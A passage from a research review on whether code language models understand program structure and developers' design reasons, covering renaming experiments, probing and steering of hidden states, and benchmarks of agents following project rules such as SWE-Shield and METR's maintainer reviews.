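| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Look-alike names lowered scores by 14.1 points on average, while misleading names lowered them by only 3.2. If the models had been relying on what the names meant, misleading names should have done the most harm. DeepSeek V3 showed a similar pattern on the classes, falling from 90.0% to 69.3% with look-alikes but only to 88.8% with misleading names. So a good part of the loss probably came from difficulty telling the variables apart. People would have that difficulty too, and it is weak evidence of whether a model understands the code.

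The researchers found another cause by having GPT-4o generate new inputs with different correct outputs, then counting how often a model still gave the output for the old input. On contest code with its original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick nine times. With look-alike names, each did it five times. With misleading names, GPT-4o did it twice and Llama 4 Maverick three times. The familiar names had apparently helped the models remember particular programs along with their answers. A benchmark score that depends on such memories overstates how well a model knows conventions and the reasons for them.

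The samples were small, with 37 classes and 96 contest solutions, and none of the four models is current. On the contest code, the two models that performed best with the original names also had the smallest drop in performance with look-alikes. This may mean that stronger models depend less on names, but four models are too few to establish this.

### The same tasks for students and models

To judge how much a model's loss of accuracy after renaming means, we need to know how much accuracy people lose. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested 50 computer science undergraduates. Each student had 75 minutes to predict the outputs of 12 short Python or JavaScript functions, using pencil and paper. Some functions had their original variable names, some had uninformative names, and some had misleading names taken from other programs.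 Others had rearranged steps, which made the order of execution harder to follow, and the rest had both rearranged steps and uninformative names.

The students found this hard, getting 40.5% right with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. The effect of uninformative names differed greatly between the two languages. In JavaScript they cut accuracy from 43.3% to 21.3%, while in Python they raised it from 37.5% to 52.5%. The researchers suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, and that without them students traced the code more carefully. Each figure for a single language comes from only 47 to 67 answers, so luck may also have played a part.

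Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same tasks to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four were reasoning models, trained to write out their thinking before answering. The others were a general chat model and two models specialised in code. For each model, the researchers calculated a rank correlation with the students' results. This is 1 if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for the model and the students, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

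The reasoning models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. The others had correlations of 0.02 to 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Specialising in code evidently didn't help, which fits an earlier result. In *The Code Barrier*, Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on obfuscated Java and found that general-purpose models coped better than code-focused ones.

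The students and the reasoning models may have matched because both had to work through the code step by step, so both found it harder when there was more to keep track of. The strongest reasoning models did much worse when the researchers limited how much the models could write before answering. Phi-4 Mini matched the students most closely in which tasks it found hard, but it never got more than 6% right in any version.

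The two best models reacted to names differently from the students:

| Correct answers (%) | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Rearranged steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 |

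These models did almost as well without informative names, so they could follow the structure. But they often made mistakes when a name suggested something false. Misleading names lowered the better model's score by 12 points, more than rearranging the steps did. The students' scores fell more when the steps were rearranged.

The paper calls the students in the last row experts and takes their results as a sign that experts reason from structure. They were undergraduates who reported more than a year's experience in the language. Their percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that misleading names hurt these students less than they hurt the models. Professional programmers and larger models might both do better. All seven models were small enough to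 run on a good home computer, and the newest was from 2025.

### A model that corrects names and then keeps them

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. One test program draws a network of points that repel each other as if by a physical force, and Guzmán Lorenzo named that force `attraction`.

In readable code, the model used the signs in the formulas to identify and correct such wrong names. Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the program, scrambling its structure and hiding the names in an encoded table, and asked the model to make it readable again. In all eight ordinary runs, the model decoded the wrong names and kept them. It did the same in all five runs on a second program, which finds the shortest path between two points.

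The model had read the code correctly, though. In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, it used a wrong name but described the operation correctly, for example by writing "repulsion force strength" in a comment beside `attraction`. Telling it to check every name against the mathematics made no difference, nor did warning it that the names might be deliberately wrong. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, the model kept the wrong names in only one of five runs on the first program and in none on the second.

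The model may have treated the task as restoring the original text, in which case keeping `attraction` was reasonable. Or it may have detected that the name didn't fit and kept it anyway. Either way, a researcher who looked only at the names in the output would have badly underestimated how well the model read the structure. The same problem could affect a contrast case. A model might detect that the clinic's reason for using the database module no longer holds and still copy the module call, because it interprets the request as leaving the design alone.

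This is a small study by one person, who wrote the test programs and scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. Each test on readable code was run only once.

### Working out the missing names

If a model can read structure, it should also be able to suggest names for code whose names are missing. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested this on 51 recent Java projects with Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMo 3.1 32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

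In one example, Qwen received a method called `g()`, along with the rest of its class and the methods that call it or that it calls. The method checks whether a file can be read and returns true or false. Qwen named it `isReadable`, the original name. That took some understanding of what the method does, and knowledge that Java programmers usually start the name of a true-or-false method with `is`. Qwen recovered three of the five missing names exactly. For the other two, it suggested `getResource` instead of `getURL` and `logger` instead of `log`.

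Qwen did have other names to use. Obfuscators rename a project's own code but not its calls to outside libraries, so `canRead` and `isDirectory` were still there. A reader could guess `isReadable` from `canRead` without thinking much about structure.

Across all projects, the best combination of model and context recovered 16.4% of names exactly. For fields, which hold an object's data, the best result was 32.9%. Four older techniques averaged 1.9%. An exact match is a strict standard, as `logger` shows, and the models probably scored lower because the main tests had them answer directly instead of reasoning first. They were much better at identifying which names an obfuscator had replaced, with an F1 score of up to 91.6%.

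Seeing the whole class generally led to better names, but names in longer methods were harder to recover. The low rate of exact matches also shows how much a name can depend on things outside the program's structure. For example, the steps of the clinic's program don't determine whether its developers call a visit an appointment, a booking or a slot.

### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

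A compiled program is harder to read than renamed source code. The compiler discards the comments and usually most of the names, leaving a long series of processor instructions. Decompiling means writing source code that would produce those instructions. Hobbyists do this with old video games to repair them, modify them or move them to new machines. In *matching* decompilation, they aim for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original.

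This used to take groups of volunteers years for a moderately sized game. In October 2026 the website decomp.dev, which tracked such projects, announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, found recent models much better at following complex directions and, with enough guidance, at writing natural code. GPT-6 Astra was one of these models.

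In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, the programmer Heumann (2026) describes working for three months with AI agents and other hobbyists to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. They aimed for an accurate and complete recreation. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009, and reports that 83% of functions match the original byte for byte.

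This is strong evidence that agents of late 2026 can work from structure. Matching a function to the byte demands far more than predicting one output, and a model that relied mainly on names would not get far with a compiled game. However, the test did not exclude names entirely. Encounter also credits the models with looking up symbols and debug information, which are names and notes that sometimes survive in a released program or turn up elsewhere. People also guided the work.

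The agents also had an answer to check against, which TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* identifies as a large part of their success. They can compile an attempt, compare it with the original and try again. If an agent had a 10% chance of matching a function on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one match in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the comparison would show which attempt matched. (Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent can learn from the differences.) A high match rate therefore doesn't mean that the agents understood most functions at first reading.

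The check also covers only what reaches the compiled program. Source code with quite different names can produce the same bytes, and Parnas remarked that source code with a different design can too. Compilers often copy a short function into every place that calls it. If a compiler did this with `save_appointment`, an agent could match the clinic's program byte for byte with source code that writes to the database directly in each of those places. The program would work correctly and the audit log would be complete, but the clinic's developers would no longer have a database module.

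## What models represent internally about code

A model's output doesn't always reflect the information it has computed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept the name `attraction` for a force that it correctly described as repulsive. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for such information directly. As the model processes a token, each layer updates the hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that the model eventually uses to compute its prediction. If hidden states contained facts about what a program does, that would be evidence that the model has learned more than how code usually looks.

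### How a probe can mislead

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and p is the estimated probability that the fact is true. The model itself doesn't change. To find out whether a model registers that a function writes to the clinic's database, one could collect hidden states from functions that do and functions that don't, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

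Suppose this probe is right 95% of the time. The model's hidden states may encode what each function does. But they also encode the text itself, so the probe may instead have learned that functions with names beginning `save_` write to the database. A more powerful probe can learn more patterns like this on its own.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to deal with the problem. Researchers train a second probe on random labels, such as an arbitrary part of speech for each word. If that probe does nearly as well as the real one, the real one's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Random labels wouldn't reveal the `save_` shortcut, though, because they destroy the pattern the shortcut depends on.

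The model may also never use what the probe finds. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may recover an answer from a hidden state even when the model's remaining layers cannot decode it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish what the model computes from what the probe computes. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each training text showed five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The text never showed where the robot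 was between the start and the result. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

The probes then predicted the missing steps from the model's hidden state as it wrote each command: which way the robot was facing at that point, how far it was from its starting position, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. A score combining the accuracy on all three reached 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a two-layer network. In the second half of training, the score rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

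Some of the information concerned commands that the model had not yet written. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with a score of 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the current state would not change. One command ahead, the same assumption beat the probe by 83.9% to 79.2%. (The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, which had to estimate the current state, while the assumption started from the true one.)

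To test whether the probes were working out the robot's state themselves, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, `turnRight` turned the robot left and `turnLeft` turned it right. In another, every command got a different meaning. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original hidden states. A probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones if the hidden states held only a list of commands, but less easily if they held the robot's actual state.

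| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fell in every case, so the model had done some of the interpretation, though it's harder to say how much. Swapping left and right made little difference, perhaps because a probe can easily compute the mirror image of a path. Reassigning all the commands made a larger difference, but four of the five commands then turned the robot, compared with two originally, which might make its direction harder for any probe to track.

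The version of Karel used here is also very small. The programs had no loops, conditions or variables, and none in the training data was longer than ten commands. A computer picked the commands at random, so the programs followed no conventions and had no reasons behind them. The experiment shows that learning to predict text can lead a model to track what a program does, but it couldn't have shown anything about why people write programs as they do.

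### Syntax, types and the jobs that variables do

Early evidence suggested that models trained on human code represent its syntax better than its behaviour. *AST-Probe* (2022) recovered whole syntax trees, which show how the parts of the code nest, from the hidden states of five models. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared syntax with semantics in seven models, including CodeBERT and StarCoder, scoring its probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that tested whether two pieces of code were close in the syntax tree scored above 0.7 in many layers. Probes for dependencies between statements scored lower (above 0.6 for CodeBERT), and probes for the order in which statements can run scored lowest.

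That is roughly what we would expect if the models represented the form of code better than its behaviour. But a low score can also mean that the information is there in a form the probe can't detect. Ma and colleagues suspect this is true of the larger models, which scored no better than the small ones. All seven models are now several generations old.

Another way to separate form from meaning is to look for something that programming languages express differently. *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) did this with variable types, such as whether `x` holds a whole number or text. It looked for attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. In each model it found heads that linked a variable's name to its declared type in Python, Java and Go alike, although the three languages write declarations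 differently.

A probe trained on one language could usually identify types in another, with 72% to 100% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the shared heads, the Python probes' accuracy on Python code fell from 100% to between 30% and 55%. The Java probes were still 85% to 98% accurate on Java, so the models seem to have had another source of information about Java types. The study measured only probe accuracy, not whether the models wrote worse code without these heads. It also left function scope (where in a program a name is valid) for later work, although the abstract mentions it.

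Code can state a variable's type, but it usually doesn't state the variable's purpose. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other study to probing for purpose. It uses eleven roles that the researcher Jorma Sajaniemi defined to describe how programmers use variables. For example, a "stepper" moves through predictable values, a "gatherer" adds up incoming values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. In the clinic's code, `n = n + 1` might step through a list of rooms, while `n = n + visits` gathers a total. Both are additions, so telling them apart requires information about where the values come from.

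The researchers automatically labelled variables by role in 126,926 files and probed five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes beat classifiers that had only the variable's name or only the text of the code. Renaming the variable barely affected them, which is consistent with the better results from the renaming experiments. A harder test used 1,698 pairs of code samples, each with an original and an edited version in which the variable no longer had its role. The probes gave the original the higher score in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the classifier that used the code's text. But in a yes-or-no test, they classified the variable as still having its old role in about 70% of the edited versions. The edit therefore usually lowered a probe's score, but often not enough to produce a "no".

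### Whether the code will work

Other probes are trained to predict whether code is correct. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs in which agents based on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on real repositories. They measured their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Probes that predicted whether the code currently passed its tests reached an AUC of 0.83, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Those trained on the real labels also did better than guessing on a benchmark they had not been trained on.

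Silva and colleagues also report that the hidden states predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent makes them. At that distance, the AUC for Laguna-XS.2 was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. Planning is not the only possible explanation. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program may often have stayed the same over those 25 steps. The probes might also have picked up how hard the task was. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a small Qwen model's hidden state before it had written anything to predict whether it would solve a programming problem, with an AUC of 0.88. Adjusting for the length of the problem reduced this only to 0.84, but length is an incomplete measure of difficulty.

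### Changing the hidden state

All these probes leave open whether the models use the information. Silva and colleagues themselves warn that "decodability is not causality". To test for causes, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model writes:

h′ = h + c × v

Here v is a direction that stands for some property, and c sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state for code with the property minus the average for code without it.

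Steering a model's activations can change its usual choices. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) shifted three models' choices of programming language and library, sometimes against the prompt's instructions. Steering can also help a model use knowledge it already has. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024), renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict the wrong type. Steering along the difference in activations between the original and edited code could restore correct predictions, so the model had not simply lost the ability to work out the type.

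Results for correctness are poorer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features for correct and incorrect code in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's hidden states down into many separate features. One feature predicted errors with an F1 score of 0.82, but the small model got most of the problems wrong, so predicting an error every time could have scored about as well. Steering the model towards correctness fixed 4% of the wrong programs and broke 15% of the right ones.

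Vasson and colleagues had similar trouble with variable roles. In Gemma 3 12B, removing a role's feature made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but the resulting program passed its tests in only 15. The features were not clearly better than random ones when counting only changes that left a working program. These roles can be read from the hidden states, but nobody has shown that the models rely on them when writing code.

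Information can even be easiest to read in one place and have its effect in another. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, ranked attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how well a probe could tell safe code from vulnerable code using each head's output. They then switched off the top 256 one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. The two rankings were unrelated. Steering the heads that mattered, together with others that affected correctness, reduced one kind of vulnerability from 64.7% of programs to none. For another kind it did almost nothing except make more programs wrong. (The researchers chose the settings on the test questions, so the best results are probably flattering.)

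### Security as a shared purpose

The steering result most relevant to developers' reasons comes from cryptography. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, each pair differing in one security choice. The weak program might use the hash function SHA-1 where the secure one uses SHA-256, or scramble a password 100 times instead of 100,000. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state for the weak program from the hidden state for the secure one.

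These differences depended more on the kind of mistake than on the language. Fixes for the same mistake in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with about 0.1 for fixes for different mistakes in the same language. Most fixes still partly shared a direction, and adding this shared direction raised the proportion of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models. A shared direction calculated without any examples of the mistake being tested still raised the proportion by 4 to 13 points.

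Replacing a hash function and repeating a calculation more times have nothing in common as text, but both make an attacker's job harder. This shared purpose is the best evidence so far that a model's hidden states group design choices by something like their reasons. However, security guides recommend all of these fixes, and careful programmers tend to make several of them in the same program, so a direction for "code that follows security advice" would produce the same results.

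The two could differ in a program that uses SHA-1 only to detect accidental duplicates among its own files, where there is no attacker to worry about. Lu and colleagues couldn't test this because their labels came from a fixed policy under which SHA-1 is always a mistake.

### What it would take to find a reason

A model that had learned only names and common phrases would not track a robot's position or distinguish a running total from a counter, so these findings count against the view that models learn only how code looks. They are not evidence that a model represents the reason for a design, because the same behaviour can have different reasons, as with the clinic's module. No published study seems to have looked for such reasons inside a model. Research on how models handle design patterns and architecture has studied their output.

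To show that a model has learned how developers make design decisions, its hidden state would have to connect a fact about the project to the decision that depends on it. A feature that responds to the word "audit" would show only that the model represents the topic.

The bulk import offers a way to test for that connection. First, researchers would train a probe to detect whether the database keeps its own complete log, using many projects that express this in different words. They would then steer along the probe's direction while the model writes the import, in a project where only the module keeps a log, so that the model proceeds as if the database kept one too. As before, R is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the fast bulk import and the module. The result to look at is

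D = (change in R when the reason is the audit) − (change in R when the reason is a replaceable database)

If steering makes the odds of a bulk import 20 times as high in the audit project and 1.1 times as high in the other, D is ln 20 − ln 1.1, or about 2.9. A model that drops the module at any sign of a database log would change its choice equally in both projects, so D would be about zero. Steering along random directions of the same size should also give a D of about zero, and the code the steered model writes should still pass its tests.

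Even a large D might have a simpler explanation. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the most effective steering vectors come from moments when the model is about to produce the target behaviour. The probe's direction might therefore represent "about to write a bulk import" rather than a fact about the log. To rule this out, researchers could steer the model during a different task that depends on the same fact, such as answering the auditor's question about where to find the history of changes.

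This experiment needs a model whose hidden states researchers can access, and the largest model in these studies had 35 billion parameters. The experiment would be worth running even on a model that always chooses the module, because its hidden states might still differ when the reason no longer holds.

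## Whether models follow a project's own rules

When a rule matches common practice, as the clinic's does, we can't tell whether a model that follows it is adapting to the project or only reproducing the usual form. Unusual rules are a better test, as long as the model can find them in the project's code, documents or history.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested for this difference with 40 small Python projects built for the purpose. Each had working code, tests and an instruction file, a text file (usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) where developers tell coding agents how to work on their project. Each also came with a request for a new feature that required four or five choices, each between two conventions. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file specified the other. The researchers varied which convention appeared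 in the code, so an agent that always wrote its own preferred form would have agreed with the instruction file only about half the time.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the instruction file in about 90% of the choices, even though all the existing code did the opposite. This counts against the idea that models follow an unusual rule only where nearby code shows them how.

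But they may have adapted to the wrong thing. The researchers assume that the developers changed their code and forgot to update the file, in which case new code should match the existing code. A team that had just adopted a new convention and hadn't yet converted its old code would have the same files, but would want new code to follow the file instead. A careful developer would check the history to see which changed last. The researchers' remedy was to add a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code and report any inconsistency, so the agent doesn't have to work out which is current.

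### Rules in instruction files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of the projects that have instruction files. The rules were most often about code conventions, building the program or how the agent should work.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents generally followed the instructions. For example, they used uv, a program for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. However, projects that mention uv are probably set up for it, so the agents may have had other clues. The developers' files raised the proportion of tasks solved by only 2.4 percentage points, which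 could easily be chance, and made the agents noticeably more expensive to run.

These findings are compatible because the tests check whether a program works, while many of the instructions are about other things. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two agents with and without such files and found that the agents failed tasks because they lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project. To find out whether agents follow a project's rules, researchers therefore have to check compliance with those rules directly.

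*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models followed instructions on 217 tasks. Each task had an average of about 33 yes-or-no checks, drawn from instruction files, the user's requests, the agent's built-in instructions and other sources. Three language models judged the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of the checks, but it passed every check in only 28.1% of the tasks. The other models passed 80% to 84% of the checks, and passed every check in 10% to 18% of the tasks.

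If Opus 4.5 had passed each check independently with a probability of 0.856, it would have passed all 33 in only about 0.6% of the tasks (0.856³³). It did far better than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Ding and colleagues also wrote a few tasks in which the project's documents contradicted the user. Opus 4.5 followed the user two-thirds of the time, which is reasonable if the user has the authority to overrule the documents.

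Agents can also break a written rule because they never read it. They usually load AGENTS.md automatically but have to open most other documents themselves. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study of projects' policies on AI contributions, in which agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them.

Even agents that have been given a project's rules don't always follow them. The same paper cites a test of ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 67.0% when agents had the rules only in their instructions, and 88.3% with the checks. The rules were the same both times, so the checks must have helped the agents apply them.

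### Rules that appear only in code reviews

Developers don't put all their rules in an instruction file. Reviewers sometimes state a rule only when a contributor breaks it. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such reviews to build a benchmark, SWE-Shield.

The rules in SWE-Shield are called design constraints. Each one limits which working solutions a project will accept, and it applies only under certain conditions. It consists of a design problem and one or more acceptable ways to solve it, with the reasons for each, the conditions under which it applies and some example code. SWE-Shield excludes simple style rules and descriptions of bugs.

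To find the constraints, a language model read review discussions six comments at a time and picked out suggestions about design. It then compared the code before and after the review to see whether the contributor had adopted each suggestion. The researchers grouped similar suggestions and had a model combine them into 10,885 constraints. Two experts considered 90.4% of a sample valid. After people had checked which constraints were relevant to which issues, the benchmark contained 1,787 constraints for 495 issues from six projects, or about 3.6 per issue.

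For each patch and each constraint, three language models vote on whether the patch satisfies the constraint, violates it or does something to which it doesn't apply. The design satisfaction rate over N issues is

DSR = (1/N) × Σ Satisfied(i)

where Satisfied(i) is 1 if at least one constraint applies to the patch for issue i and the patch satisfies every constraint that applies, and 0 otherwise.

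The issues come from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, which has much larger changes (about 198 lines on average, compared with 13). These are the results, as percentages of patches:

| Agent and model | Source of issues | Passed the tests | Satisfied all applicable constraints | Violated at least one | No constraint applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.44 | 41.50 | 39.92 | 18.58 |
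| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.18 | 40.71 | 43.08 | 16.21 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30.43 | 39.13 | 41.11 | 19.76 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.69 | 50.20 | 37.15 | 12.65 |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.25 | 32.64 | 43.39 | 23.97 |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.75 | 39.17 | 36.67 | 24.17 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 76.95 | 42.80 | 36.21 | 20.99 |

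The satisfaction rates, which range from 32.64% to 50.20%, understate how well the models follow constraints. A patch to which no constraint applies lowers the rate even though it breaks no rule. Without those patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every applicable constraint 57% of the time on the Pro issues. A patch also has to satisfy every applicable constraint to count. A model that satisfied each of three constraints independently with a probability of 0.8 would satisfy all three in only about 51% of its patches (0.8³). So these models may well follow most individual constraints, as the models in OctoBench followed most individual instructions.

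Better programming ability made little difference. With the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its satisfaction rate was only nine percentage points higher.

### Two rules from Django

In one of the issues, Django, a framework for building websites, returned duplicate results from database queries. A contributor made the obvious fix by adding `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicate rows, and the project accepted the change because it passed the tests. Developers reverted it after finding that `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports.

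The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers of a new pull request compared `distinct()` with two alternatives. One was `dict.fromkeys()`, which removes duplicates in Python after the database has returned them. They chose the other, `Exists()`, which has the database check only whether a matching record exists, so the duplicates never arise.

An agent running Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake as the first human contributor by using `distinct()`, and it passed all the tests. This was as much an undetected bug as a broken rule, since `distinct()` would have given wrong results on PostgreSQL even if no reviewer had objected. But a developer who remembered that Django has to work with several databases would have had a reason to check.

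The other rule concerns `lock()`, which tries to lock a file so that other programs can't change it at the same time. `lock()` should catch only `BlockingIOError`, which Python raises when another program already holds the lock. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a broad class that also includes problems such as a full disk. Code that calls `lock()` could then treat a disk problem as a sign that another program is using the file.

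Yu and colleagues think that agents miss such constraints because general training doesn't cover project-specific knowledge. That explains the first case better than the second. Python programmers commonly advise each other to catch only the errors they expect, so a model could have written `lock()` correctly by applying that advice, without reading Django's reviews.

### How reliable the verdicts are

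Whether a patch passes the tests tells us very little about whether it satisfies the constraints. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which for two yes-or-no properties is

V = √(χ²/n)

where n is the number of patches and χ² measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the properties were unrelated. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is perfect. The highest value was 0.1157, for Lingxi with Kimi K2. About 36% of its patches that passed the tests satisfied the constraints, compared with 24% of those that failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Pro issues, the figures were 53% and 48%.

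The true association may be somewhat stronger. Yu and colleagues say they excluded cases where no constraint applied, but their values of V match the published percentages only if those cases count as violations. The tests are also imperfect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* warns that scores increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. A model that had memorized an accepted patch could satisfy the project's constraints without having learned them.

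The judges are language models too. At least two of the three agreed in 95.25% of cases, but models can make the same mistake, and human experts agreed with only 80.8% of the verdicts they checked in a sample of 318 patches. One false violation is enough to fail a patch, so if the judges wrongly found a violation for one constraint in ten, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) of perfect patches with three applicable constraints would fail.

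Yu and colleagues also noticed that some patches that developers had approved did not fully satisfy the constraints, though they don't say how many. The constraints came from reviewers, who often state a rule because a contributor's first draft has broken it, so many human first drafts would presumably fail too. SWE-Shield has no human score, so we can't tell from it how much worse the models are than people.

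### Which patches maintainers would accept

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (developers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. As a human baseline, they also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. Nobody told them which patches came from models.

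The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers would have sent back almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. The projects' standards may have changed, or reviewers may disagree about what the standards require. Either way, even an experienced contributor might not get a perfect score on a benchmark made from reviewers' comments, such as SWE-Shield.

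Maintainers rejected some patches for reasons unrelated to local rules, such as failing to solve the problem or breaking other code. They rejected others for poor quality, but METR's category for this includes wordy code as well as departures from the project's standards. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise after feedback. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so more recent models may do better.

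### Giving the model the rule

A model may break a project's rule because it doesn't know the rule. To see how often this happens, Yu and colleagues gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell only from 37.15% to 30.80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.92% to 35.27%. For every model except GPT-5, the revised patches also passed fewer tests. In one example, the agent was supposed to use the project's existing code to find minimum and maximum values. It recognised this but did not make that code the first choice, so its patch still sometimes did the calculation itself.

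Some of the remaining violations could be the judges' mistakes. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using tests instead of judges. The researchers took rules from reviewers' requests in real pull requests, found places in other projects where the same rules would make sense, and planted bugs there. Each of the 303 tasks has one test for the bug and another for the rule. They also wrote two repairs for each task, one that fixes the bug but breaks the rule and one that fixes it and follows the rule, to confirm that a fix could follow the rule but wouldn't do so automatically.

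In one task, a program should report an error when it tries to export a type of data that the file format doesn't support. The first test only requires an error. The project's rule also requires the error message to name the unsupported type, here `complex128`, which presumably helps users find the problem in their data.

Four models attempted every task twice, once with the rule in their instructions and once without:

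| Model | Fixed the bug, rule not given (%) | Fixed the bug, rule given (%) | Working repairs that followed the rule, not given (%) | Working repairs that followed the rule, given (%) |
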